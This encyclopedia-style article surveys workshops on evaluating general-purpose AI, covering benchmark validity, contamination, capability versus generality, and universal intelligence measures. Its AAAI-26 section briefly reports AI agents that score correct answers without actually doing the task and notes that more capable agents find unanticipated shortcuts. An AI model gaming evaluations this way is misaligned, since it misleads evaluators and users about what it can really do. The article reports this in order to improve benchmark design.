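# Workshops and research programmes on evaluating artificial general intelligence: aims, methods and open problems

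## What does it mean to evaluate a general-purpose AI system?

Evaluating an AI system means observing how it behaves on chosen tasks and drawing conclusions about the system. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, this involved a fairly narrow range of tasks, because most systems did one thing, such as playing chess or turning speech into text. General-purpose AI systems are built for many kinds of task, including tasks their designers did not foresee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion. It usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ, as do opinions on how to recognise it. Since about 2009, researchers have held workshops and run research programmes on how to test such systems.

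Nobody can test a general-purpose AI system on every task it might be given, so evaluators test it on some tasks and infer how well it would do on the rest. Many of the disagreements in the field are about when that inference is justified.

### Tasks and abilities

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo concludes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, that success at one task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. For example, computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s, but AI needed about 20 more years to reach human level at Go, another board game of pure strategy, and the programs that managed it used completely different methods.

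Image labelling has a similar problem within a single task. Neural networks learned to label photographs rather well, in some cases as well as people. But Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues noted in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that slight departures from the training data, or nonsense pictures, could easily fool the networks. A high score did not show that they recognised objects in the way someone seeing the score would assume.

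Tests like these are task-oriented: the evaluator specifies a task, decides what counts as doing it well, and measures how well the system does it. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey whose later journal version bears the title "Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement", writes the usual score as a weighted average:

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)]

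Here μ is a problem in the test, R(μ) is the system's result on it, E is the expected value (since results can vary between tries), and p(μ) is the problem's weight. Changing the weights can change the average a great deal, even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on chess problems and 0.1 on translation. Its average is 0.5 if the two count equally, but 0.82 if chess carries nine tenths of the weight. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues more generally that unless evaluators also look at how success varies with difficulty, they have only an average that shifts arbitrarily with the choice of tasks. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hernández-Orallo wrote that such an average is useful only while the mix of problems and the conditions of use stay the same, which they almost never do.

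Task-oriented evaluation is still useful when the task is known, as when someone buys a machine to read postcodes. For systems whose future tasks are unknown, Hernández-Orallo proposed ability-oriented evaluation, which uses results on many tasks to estimate an underlying ability that should carry over to new ones. An ability, in this sense, is a property of the system that helps it do well across a range of tasks. It may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving a car. Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) defends this approach by arguing that results for particular tasks have "no explanatory power or predictability" beyond those tasks.

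AI researchers have long run a planning competition, but it does not test planning as an ability. The competing programs only plan, and they cannot tell when some other problem calls for planning. Researchers decide that when they build a planner into a larger system. To test planning as an ability, evaluators would have to set a varied range of problems and see whether the system used planning where it helped.

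In 2014 few AI systems were general enough to make evaluating their abilities urgent. Now a single large language model (LLM), a network trained on very large amounts of text, can translate, write software and sit an examination. Ability-oriented evaluation is still harder than task-oriented evaluation, because nobody can observe an ability directly. Evaluators must decide what the ability is, choose exercises meant to require it, and then show that they do. Hernández-Orallo conceded in his survey that some of the proposals it described might be heading in the wrong direction.

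### What a benchmark measures

Researchers usually evaluate AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. The problems are a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they could not verify directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to apply it to 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. They judged GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics questions, but were warier of treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. Its problems also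 require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could fail because it lacks any of the three. The choice of questions can also make results misleading. For example, an exam that forbids calculators will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so these figures describe academic practice up to 2024, not the whole field.

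Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a system's training data. Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are also available. When researchers tested models on newly written questions resembling GSM8K's, scores fell significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They also describe a slower process that doesn't require contamination, in which many teams work for years to raise the same score and keep the techniques that suit that benchmark.

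The usual remedy is a held-out test, which its makers keep private so that nobody can train on it. Psychologists have long kept professional IQ tests unpublished because people would otherwise practise on them. Hernández-Orallo's survey found very few AI evaluations in 2014 that kept their problems secret until the test took place. The greater risk then was that a system's programmers had seen the answers, rather than the system itself. A program can pass a small public test by using what the survey calls the "big switch", in which it recognises the type of problem and runs the solution its programmers wrote for that type. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe used this method to write a program of under 1,000 lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests, and they stated clearly that it was not intelligent.

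A human baseline is the set of scores that a described sample of people obtained on the same tasks under the same conditions. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed one experiment that comes close to the ideal. Each subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. The setting was the same for 1,472 people, five macaques and six kinds of neural network. Yet only 32.4% of the papers in the 2025 review compared models with people at all. Even a sound baseline is easy to misuse. Hernández-Orallo objects to treating the human average as the threshold for "human-level performance", because it hides how widely people differ. He would rather report where a machine falls in the whole distribution of human scores.

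### Capability and generality

Evaluators can estimate how difficult a task is from the task itself. For example, a rat that must tell a new smell from those it has already met has a harder task when it has met 60 smells than when it has met six. Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from who fails, so a question that most people get wrong counts as hard.

Once we can measure the difficulty of tasks, we can separate two meanings of "general intelligence": capability, which is how hard a task a system can do, and generality, which is how broadly it succeeds across different kinds of task. The psychologist Edward Thorndike drew a similar distinction in 1927, in a passage quoted at the start of Hernández-Orallo's (2017) chapter *From Tasks to Tests*. He used "altitude" for the difficulty at which a person reached a given rate of success, and "width" for the rate of success at a given difficulty.

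Average scores don't separate a system's capability from its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine two systems that each attempt six tasks of four items. Each gets 15 of the 24 items right, so they have the same average.

| System | Scores on the six tasks | Average | Variance | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on three, 0.75 on three | 0.625 | 0.016 | At all levels of difficulty, including every item from one domain |
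| B | 1 on three, 0.75 on one, 0 on two | 0.625 | 0.203 | Mainly on the harder items |

B looks more general than A when the items are sorted by difficulty, even though A scores something on every task and B scores nothing on two. B handles the easy items consistently and does much worse as they get harder. A misses easy items as well as hard ones, and it cannot handle one domain at all. On this view, a system is fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. A simple assistant that could do every easy task but nothing harder would be general but not very capable.

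Capability and generality can also differ in real data. When the same team compared people and programs on letter series (given a, d, g, j, the next letter is m), two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall. They solved some difficult series that followed the pattern they knew but failed simple series that followed other patterns, so they were capable but less general than most of the 48 human participants. Which program ranks as most general depends on how difficulty is measured. In a test of 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another.

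### Who wants to know, and why

A test that works well for one purpose can be useless for another. Bieger and colleagues, most of them at Reykjavik University, give three reasons for evaluating a general-purpose system: task-specific performance, strengths and weaknesses, and trust and predictability.

A customer who needs a system for a particular job cares about task-specific performance. If the job varies in known ways, the evaluator can test the system on a representative sample of situations and count its successes. This is ordinary task-oriented evaluation, and it is useful even for a general system, for instance when a teacher wants to see how training on one task is going.

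Finding a system's strengths and weaknesses requires a separate estimate for each of several abilities, such as reasoning by analogy, remembering distant events or ignoring distractions. A developer can use these estimates to decide what to repair, a user to judge whether the system suits a range of work, a teacher to choose methods of instruction it will respond to, and an adversary to find a weakness to exploit. A single average would not help any of them much. They also differ in how they can investigate the system. A developer can reset it, alter it and inspect its internals, while an adversary may only be able to observe its public behaviour.

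Testing a system on known situations cannot establish whether it can be trusted in situations nobody has specified yet. Bieger and colleagues propose that the evaluator gradually make the test environment less like the training environment, by adding noise, irrelevant objects or time pressure, and plot how performance declines. A system that gets gradually worse is safer to rely on than one that collapses. The reason for the decline also matters. A score of zero may mean that the system broke down or that it sensibly stopped and warned a human, so the evaluator has to examine what it did. Bieger and colleagues also propose testing whether a system understands a phenomenon by checking whether it can predict it, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and recreate it.

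Their sharpest criticism is that most tests measure a system at a single moment, although a general system has to keep learning. They propose measuring how a system changes as it learns. An evaluator could train a system on one task and then on another, and compare its performance on the second task with that of a system trained only on the second. Earlier learning may help, as driving one vehicle helps with driving the next, or it may interfere. New learning can also erase old skills, a common failure in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting.

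Most of this was an agenda rather than a method. Bieger and colleagues acknowledged that they could not solve many of the problems, and some of their measures needed a theory of how tasks relate to one another, which did not yet exist. But they firmly concluded that, given the variety of systems and purposes, the search for a single test, "or even a standard battery of tests", is futile.

### Three recurring aims

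Research on evaluating general intelligence has three recurring aims, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. The most practical aim is to establish shared benchmarks so that results from different teams can be compared, which is often impossible at present. Hernández-Orallo observes that there is no meaningful way to average 90% on an image-recognition benchmark, 72% on a language benchmark and 570 points at Pac-Man.

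Another aim is to agree on a criterion for whether a system is general, or how general it is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, Morris and colleagues in 2023 recognised only "narrow" and "general" systems, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel responded in 2025 with five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against averaging scores across abilities, because great strength in a few can hide weakness in the rest. Evaluators must also decide how to use a measure of generality. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that a competition could require a minimum level of generality from every entrant or combine generality and ability into one score, and these rules may favour different systems.

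The most ambitious aim is a framework that fits every kind of system. Hernández-Orallo describes a proposed "universal test" for any biological or artificial system, present or future, with an interface adapted to each subject and difficulty that adjusts during the test. This conflicts only partly with the verdict of futility from Reykjavik. The variety of systems and purposes is a strong argument against one fixed list of questions, but a weaker one against common scales, on which different tests for different systems could still give comparable readings. Common scales also have to meet demanding conditions. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a comparison of AI with people must start from a shared scope of tasks and shared priors, meaning the knowledge each side has before it learns anything. A person and a language model start with very different priors.

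## Which workshops took up the question, and what did they conclude?

John Laird and Pat Langley organised two workshops on evaluating human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel followed in October 2009 with the AGI Roadmap Workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. Most later meetings were short workshops attached to large AI conferences. Only a few led to a published account of what participants agreed on. The most useful account is from the 2016 workshops.

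### The roadmap workshop of 2009

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reported the results of the Knoxville workshop in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought the greatest obstacle to progress was that research groups had no common framework for working together or comparing results. There were nearly as many designs for AGI as researchers. The participants therefore wanted a map of milestones that each group could reach by its own route.

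Adams and colleagues took their end goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each. Adams and colleagues called this goal pragmatic because they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure both comprehensively and in fine detail.

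They also adapted Laird and Wray's list of eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and 12 requirements for a general system's design. One requirement is that new tasks must not force programmers to rewrite the system. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would not have met it, because moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming.

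The workshop mainly produced a set of scenarios, each combining tasks, an environment and assumptions about how the system interacts with that environment. The article gives their number as seven but describes six under their own headings. One of the six, the preschool, has a robot version and a virtual version.

| Scenario | What the system would have to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games from the picture, sound and score, including games its developers did not know about |
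| Preschool | Play, build and talk in a setting like a preschool, and take versions of the tests psychologists give young children |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the usual assessments |
| Story or scene comprehension | Watch a film and retell it in words, or turn a story into a film sequence |
| School learning | Join a real high-school class through a virtual world and keep up academically |
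| Wozniak test | Enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee |

The best-known alternative to these was the Turing test, in which a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell whether they are talking to a machine or a person. According to the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account by the participant who proposed the coffee test, the objections to the Turing test were that it set the bar too high and that it tested the wrong thing, since a machine has to fool the judge as well as show intelligence.

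The coffee test takes its name from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Its proposer thought it would be hard to cheat. Programmers could write most of the necessary skills by hand, but building a coffee machine into the robot would be much cheaper, so the only economical way to pass honestly would be to build a robot that learns household chores in general. Because this argument depends on cost, a team with enough money and enough recordings of people making coffee might pass with a robot that can do little else.

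One reason Adams and colleagues did not settle on a single test was that evaluators who start from one environment tend to choose tasks that suit it. To counter this, the group listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, social interaction and planning, from which evaluators could derive tasks for any scenario. For example, Ben moves a red ball from one box to another while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam will think the ball is. This tests whether the system can keep track of what somebody else believes.

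They were also wary of competitions, because organisers have to decide which tasks matter most or come first. Some groups started with perception and movement and others with language and logic, so any fixed order would have favoured one approach. A long list of known tasks was also vulnerable to the "big switch". The group compromised on a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in an environment that developers could not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool.

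Adams and colleagues offered a rough way to read the results. If a system did well on tasks covering half of the areas of competence, in several scenarios, its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could claim to be almost there. These figures are hard to defend, because a system that handled 13 of the 14 areas would pass the 90% mark even if the missing area was learning. Adams and colleagues conceded that their list of areas was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence, and that they saw no obvious way to derive a precise measure from it.

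### Beyond the Turing Test, 2015

In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced about a third of the judges in a Turing test that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the program got through them mainly by dodging questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't choose just then.

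The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded by proposing a test in which a program would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), offered to help carry this out, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso joined them. Marcus recalls in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* that they first looked for one test to replace Turing's, but soon considered using several instead, reasoning that no single test could measure intelligence, just as none measures athletic prowess.

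On 25 January 2015 the three gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Jia You (2015), reporting for *Science* shortly beforehand, wrote that the organisers wanted to narrow the proposals to three to five competitions and hold trials by early 2016. Veloso did not expect consensus at the first meeting, but the participants converged on a competition with multiple events, which the organisers called the Turing Championships. The participants left the list of events open.

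Most of the 13 articles in a special issue of *AI Magazine* grew out of the workshop. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso wrote in their editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2016), that intelligence has many dimensions and no single test could measure it definitively. The proposed tests included taking school science exams, answering questions about pictures, building something from a bag of parts, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

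The contributors disagreed about how far machines should be judged against people. Researchers at IBM proposed an "I-athlon", a series of varied events that computers would score and largely generate. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, wanted to stop using human intelligence, with all its biases, as the standard. Tomaso Poggio and Ethan Meyers instead proposed a test in which a program would have to match human behaviour and produce it in a way consistent with human physiology. A machine could do very well on the I-athlon and fail this test completely because it worked differently from a brain. Poggio and Meyers's test suits their aim of connecting AI with neuroscience, but it is a poor guide to what an unfamiliar kind of system can do.

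Participants also discussed what makes a good competition. Stuart Shieber of Harvard wanted prizes to go only to systems that other researchers could obtain and replicate. He also thought the tasks should be clearly beyond current AI but not hopelessly far off, and compared setting too distant a goal to offering a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time.

One of the proposed events, the Winograd Schema Challenge, soon took place. It uses sentences in which a pronoun is ambiguous unless the reader knows something about the world. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In 2016 four systems attempted 60 questions, and the winner got 58% right. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, and the pass mark was 90%.

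Language models passed that mark within a few years. Leora Morgenstern, who worked on the challenge, had presented it as a way to distinguish real comprehension from simulated comprehension. Few researchers now treat a high score on such sentences as proof of common sense, which makes the challenge an early example of a test that seemed decisive until systems could pass it.

### Evaluating General-Purpose AI, August 2016

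The Austin workshop had produced many proposals for tests but no principle for choosing among them. That problem was central to EGPAI 2016, the first workshop devoted to evaluating general-purpose AI, which took place in August 2016 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, a report whose nine authors included several organisers of the series, list three of the questions that participants considered:

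- Can the tasks and benchmarks that AI already has provide a general basis for comparing a broad range of systems?
- Can there be a theory of tasks, or of cognitive abilities, that allows more direct comparisons?
- How does an agent's degree of specialisation relate to how fast it can approach optimal performance?

The participants did not settle these questions. According to the report, the most relevant outcome was a list of what evaluators urgently needed to understand: how tasks relate to one another, what makes a task or an environment difficult, and how much depends on how the agent receives observations, including rewards and penalties. Two workshop papers, both from a group centred on Reykjavik University, show why these needs were urgent.

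One paper, by Bieger and colleagues, dismissed the search for a standard battery of tests. Much of what they wanted to measure depends on knowing how tasks are related. For example, to plot how performance declines as tasks become less like the training, they needed a measure of the distance between tasks, which nobody had. They also wanted to average a system's speed of learning over a class of tasks, which would require evaluators to put all the scores on one scale and correct for each task's size and complexity. They therefore asked for a theory of tasks and a theory of tests, so that evaluators could construct a suitable test for each system and purpose.

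The other paper, *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016), presents a prototype tool for building such tests. Evaluators assemble simulated physical tasks from small parts, such as objects, motors, sensors and goals, and can make a task slightly harder or easier by adding or removing parts. The tool records how much time and energy an agent uses, and for each task it can plot the least energy needed to complete it in a given time.

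In their simplest task, an agent has to move an object along a line to within 5 units of a target. The agent has 60 seconds, 5,000 joules and a motor with a maximum power of 200 watts. It cannot run the motor at full power the whole time, because the energy would last only 25 seconds. In a second task, the agent also has to switch on a plotter once the object is in place. The order matters because the object cannot move while the plotter is on.

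Thorarensen and colleagues trained a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions work best, on easy versions of each task. They moved the starting point further from the target as training went on, and then gave the learner 200 attempts at the full task. On the plotter task, they compared it with a controller they had written specifically for that task. The hand-written controller performed much better and more consistently, but it never improved. This bears on the workshop's question about specialisation. A specialised system can perform near its best from the start because its programmers have built in what a learner would have to discover. If a test measures only the final score, the system gets credit for its programmers' work.

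Another of their experiments shows why evaluators need a theory of difficulty. A hand-written controller had to bring 10 quantities to their target values, and then 20. The larger task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues saw this as a sign that the controller scaled well, but acknowledged that it might reflect how the task was built. Without an independent estimate of how much harder the larger task is, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

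They also found an example of how much the interface matters. Their learner could set the motor to full power forwards, full power backwards or off. When they added two half-power settings, the learner did so much worse that they removed the new settings. The extra settings would have allowed finer control of the same physical task, but reinforcement learners of this kind generally learn more slowly when they have more actions to choose from. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the learner with three settings was a more able agent than the one with five.

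Bieger and colleagues raise the related problem of how a system learns what its task is. A planning program usually receives the goal at the start, while a reinforcement learner gets only occasional hints through rewards. A child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test might fill in the boxes to make a pretty pattern. The child would score low because it was doing something else, so the score would not measure its reasoning. The same can happen with any system that has not understood the evaluator's intended task or has no reason to pursue it.

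These small experiments were run by people demonstrating a tool, and the tasks were far simpler than anything a general system would face. But they make the workshop's list more concrete. Even with one object on a line, the score depended on the choice of actions, the amount of learning the programmers had already done, and an unknown level of difficulty.

### The Machine Intelligence Workshop, December 2016

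Four months later a different group took up the same subject in Barcelona, at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then called NIPS. The seven organisers included Marco Baroni, Tomas Mikolov and Armand Joulin of Facebook AI Research. Mikolov, Baroni and colleagues noted in the official description, *Machine Intelligence @ NIPS*, that machines had succeeded at specific challenges such as Go but still lacked the hallmarks of human intelligence. They listed four: switching quickly between tasks, combining known skills to reach more complex goals, learning a new skill from a few examples, and using communication to learn more.

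The organisers also wanted to promote a benchmark called CommAI-env, a training and testing environment in which a system sent and received everything as a stream of bits and had to learn to communicate from nothing, through tasks of increasing difficulty. They hoped that discussion would help make it "the ultimate benchmark for machine intelligence". In the NIPS (2016) programme, one panel was on the basic requirements for machine intelligence, and the last panel of the day was on CommAI-env and its rivals.

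According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the speakers generally agreed that evaluators should test systems on tasks not seen in training. The speakers also agreed that tests should measure compositionality, the ability to recombine skills from earlier tasks to solve a new problem. For instance, a system that has learned to count objects and follow directions should be able to follow an instruction to stop at the third door.

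The 2016 agreement about new tasks still holds, but it is now much harder to apply. An evaluator who trained a game-playing agent knew which games it had played. Large language models are trained on so much text that evaluators often cannot tell whether a task is new to the model. It may also be unclear what "new" should mean when the training text included thousands of similar problems but not the task itself.

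The speakers disagreed about where tasks should come from. Some wanted to work from first principles, deciding what intelligence requires and designing tasks to match. Others wanted to take inspiration from people and other intelligent beings, but disagreed about whether the better model was the development of an individual, such as a child, or the evolution of a species. The roadmap workshop had chosen child development in 2009. In Barcelona, Emmanuel Dupoux gave a talk on an evolutionary perspective.

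Tasks designed from first principles are easier to generate in large numbers and need not favour creatures like us. But "all possible tasks" may be far too wide a standard. In *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Steven Hansen, who spoke at the workshop, draws on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. By that standard, no system is better than any other. Evaluators therefore have to favour some tasks, and the ones that people and animals face are a natural choice. But this choice builds the needs of particular species into the measure, which supporters of first-principles tasks wanted to avoid.

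The participants also debated the role of human language. Some found it hard to conceive of useful AI that could not communicate in language. Others thought animal intelligence was a more realistic goal and pointed to possible uses for AI without language. The most widely used general-purpose systems are now language models, which favours the first view of usefulness. These models learned mostly from existing text, not from scratch in an environment like CommAI-env. Language is still a problem for evaluation, because a test that relies on it cannot include a crow or a robot that does not talk. Comparing very different systems therefore still requires tests without language.

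Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves concluded from the two workshops that nobody had clear criteria for which tasks to include in an evaluation or how much weight to give each. Companies and universities had just released many game-like platforms for training and testing agents, which together offered thousands of tasks. The researchers compared the situation to the early years of psychometrics, before psychologists had put some order into their tests. They suggested that evaluators could find a similar order by analysing the tasks themselves or by studying which systems succeed at which tasks.

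### From general agents to the progress of the field

The second EGPAI workshop took place at the IJCAI conference in Melbourne on 20 August 2017. Its five organisers, from Australia, Spain, Sweden and Iceland, included Hernández-Orallo and Kristinn Thórisson of the Reykjavik group. The EGPAI (2017) call for papers repeats the first two questions from 2016 almost word for word. The third question is how fast an agent could reach "acceptable" performance, whereas the report on the 2016 workshop has "optimal". The new wording is more practical, because for many tasks nobody knows the optimum. The organisers also added a question about how a system's structure affects which tasks are easy or hard for it.

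The workshop had a special track for the General AI Challenge, a competition run by the company GoodAI in which entrants had to build agents that learn gradually. The organisers invited entrants to submit two to four pages on their approach and experience so far, and especially welcomed discussion of how to verify that an agent was learning gradually. They listed the main obstacles as limited training data, the number of examples an agent needs, conditions that change during learning, and catastrophic forgetting. The track would have exposed people trying to build such agents to the ideas of the 2016 workshops, but there is no known record of what the workshop's participants concluded from it.

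At the Kinds of Intelligence symposium in December 2017, Katja Hofmann (2017) of Microsoft Research gave a talk that linked the practical and theoretical sides of the subject. Her slides cite a video-game competition and the report on the 2016 workshops. They also cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence and a 2015 paper in which Jan Leike and Hutter criticised the kind of weighting the definition relies on. The symposium has no known joint conclusions either.

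By 2018 the organisers had changed the meaning of EGPAI from "Evaluating General-Purpose AI" to "Evaluating Generality and Progress in Artificial Intelligence". That July the third EGPAI workshop merged with two workshops on the design of general and autonomous systems. The AEGAP (2018) call for papers, for the joint meeting in Stockholm, lists 17 organisers, two of them from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. It describes the aim as the field's "original grand dream", agents whose general intelligence matches or exceeds that of humans. But the topics now included forecasts of AI progress, the associated risks, and whether other researchers could reproduce published results.

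Two years later, the workshop had largely dropped the general agent from its title and programme. EPAI 2020, "Evaluating Progress in AI", was to take place in Santiago de Compostela alongside ECAI, but the pandemic delayed it to 4 September. Three of its five organisers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The organisers explained in the EPAI (2020) call for papers that policy-makers needed accurate forecasts to prepare for new technologies. They considered it fairly easy to measure how well the best systems do on narrow tasks, but much harder to work out what those results imply about more general AI and its effects on society.

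The EPAI (2020) schedule shows the change. Talks covered warning signs of transformative progress, how researchers adopt and abandon benchmarks, how to tell when a large project could produce AGI, the European Commission's working definition of AI, and test facilities for weeding robots. Hao Song and Peter Flach discussed efficient benchmarks based on item response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of items together. Their talk was one of the few contributions that continued the technical work of 2016.

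The change made the workshops more relevant to governments, but it also changed what counted as an answer. A field can progress because many narrow systems each get better at one thing, without any of them becoming more general. Indicators of progress may therefore rise while the original question of how general a particular system is remains open. Neither AEGAP 2018 nor EPAI 2020 has a known statement of conclusions, so it is unclear whether participants discussed this difference.

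### Meetings since 2020

A workshop at the Santa Fe Institute in March 2021 returned to the question of what intelligence is. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* that speakers from several disciplines set out their own understanding of intelligence, with the aim of developing a taxonomy. Several speakers questioned the assumption that intelligence belongs to an individual. Melanie Moses, for example, titled her talk "All Intelligence Is Collective, but Not All Collectives Are Intelligent". The earlier workshops had mostly assumed that evaluators would test one agent at a time. That assumption is less safe now that developers run many AI agents as a team, since a team may succeed where each member would fail, or the reverse.

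The Santa Fe Institute returned to the subject in 2026 with a week on intelligence and AGI. Researchers also met at a 2025 workshop on benchmarking and evaluating AI and at the AGI-26 conference. None of the three meetings is known to have issued joint conclusions.

AAAI-26, held in Singapore in January 2026, is better documented, although several of its workshops filed no report. One of those was on the reliability of foundation models, the large models on which many AI products depend. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference* (Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) covers a workshop on benchmarks for AI agents in business, which Carnegie Mellon University, Keio University and Fujitsu organised. An agent here is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by using a web browser. The workshop accepted 33 papers, and nearly 100 people came to its invited talks.

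Much of the work there concerned realistic tasks. Fujitsu's FieldWorkArena reproduces operations at real work sites, and ServiceNow's WorkArena covers a wide range of office tasks. These benchmarks are close to the goal Nilsson set in 2005, since they use tasks people do for pay. But the organisers chose the tasks for their value to companies and did not try to show that the tasks represent work in general.

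In his talk "AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken", Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois argued that existing benchmarks lack task validity and outcome validity. Roughly, a benchmark has task validity if a system can succeed only by having the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the score reflects whether the system succeeded. Kang gave examples of agents that produced correct answers without doing the work, and of inconsistent criteria for judging results. He wanted benchmark makers to systematically check validity and look for errors in the labelled answers.

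Kang's criticism is more basic than the questions raised at EGPAI in 2016. Participants there asked how results on different tasks fit together, and assumed that each result was sound. If an agent can score well on a task without doing it, no method of weighting or comparing tasks will make the result valid. The problem is worse with more capable agents, because they are better at finding shortcuts the evaluator did not anticipate.

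Another workshop at AAAI-26 dealt with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, which the roadmap group had proposed to test with Sam and the ball. Researchers from psychology, robotics and AI still disagreed about whether systems should reproduce human social reasoning or only deliver its practical benefits, such as picking up what a speaker leaves unsaid, by whatever means. The psychologist Geoff Bird urged participants to move beyond flawed benchmarks and proposed a theory centred on how well someone generalises about the same person across situations.

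## Which tasks should count towards generality, and how much?

The 2016 workshops did not settle which tasks to include or how to weight them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that "all tasks" means nothing without a probability distribution, which is a rule that gives each task a share of the total weight. Defining a fully general system as one that does well on all tasks therefore still requires choosing the weights.

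Possible tasks cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity instead of one. The choice of weights also decides most comparisons between systems. One system beats another under every weighting only if it is at least as good at every task, which is rarely true of real systems.

### Universal intelligence

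The best-known rule for weighting tasks comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which starts from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is a task together with everything the agent interacts with while doing it. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward.

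In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, problem or exam can take this form.

Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

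- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit.

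Suppose there are only three tasks, with description lengths of 2, 5 and 8 bits. Agent A solves only the first, and agent B solves only the other two.

| Task | Description length | Weight | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 8 bits | 0.004 | 0 | 1 |
| **Unweighted average** | | | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Sum weighted by simplicity** | | | 0.25 | 0.035 |

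B solves twice as many tasks as A, but A's score is about seven times as high once simple tasks count for more.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments dominate the test.

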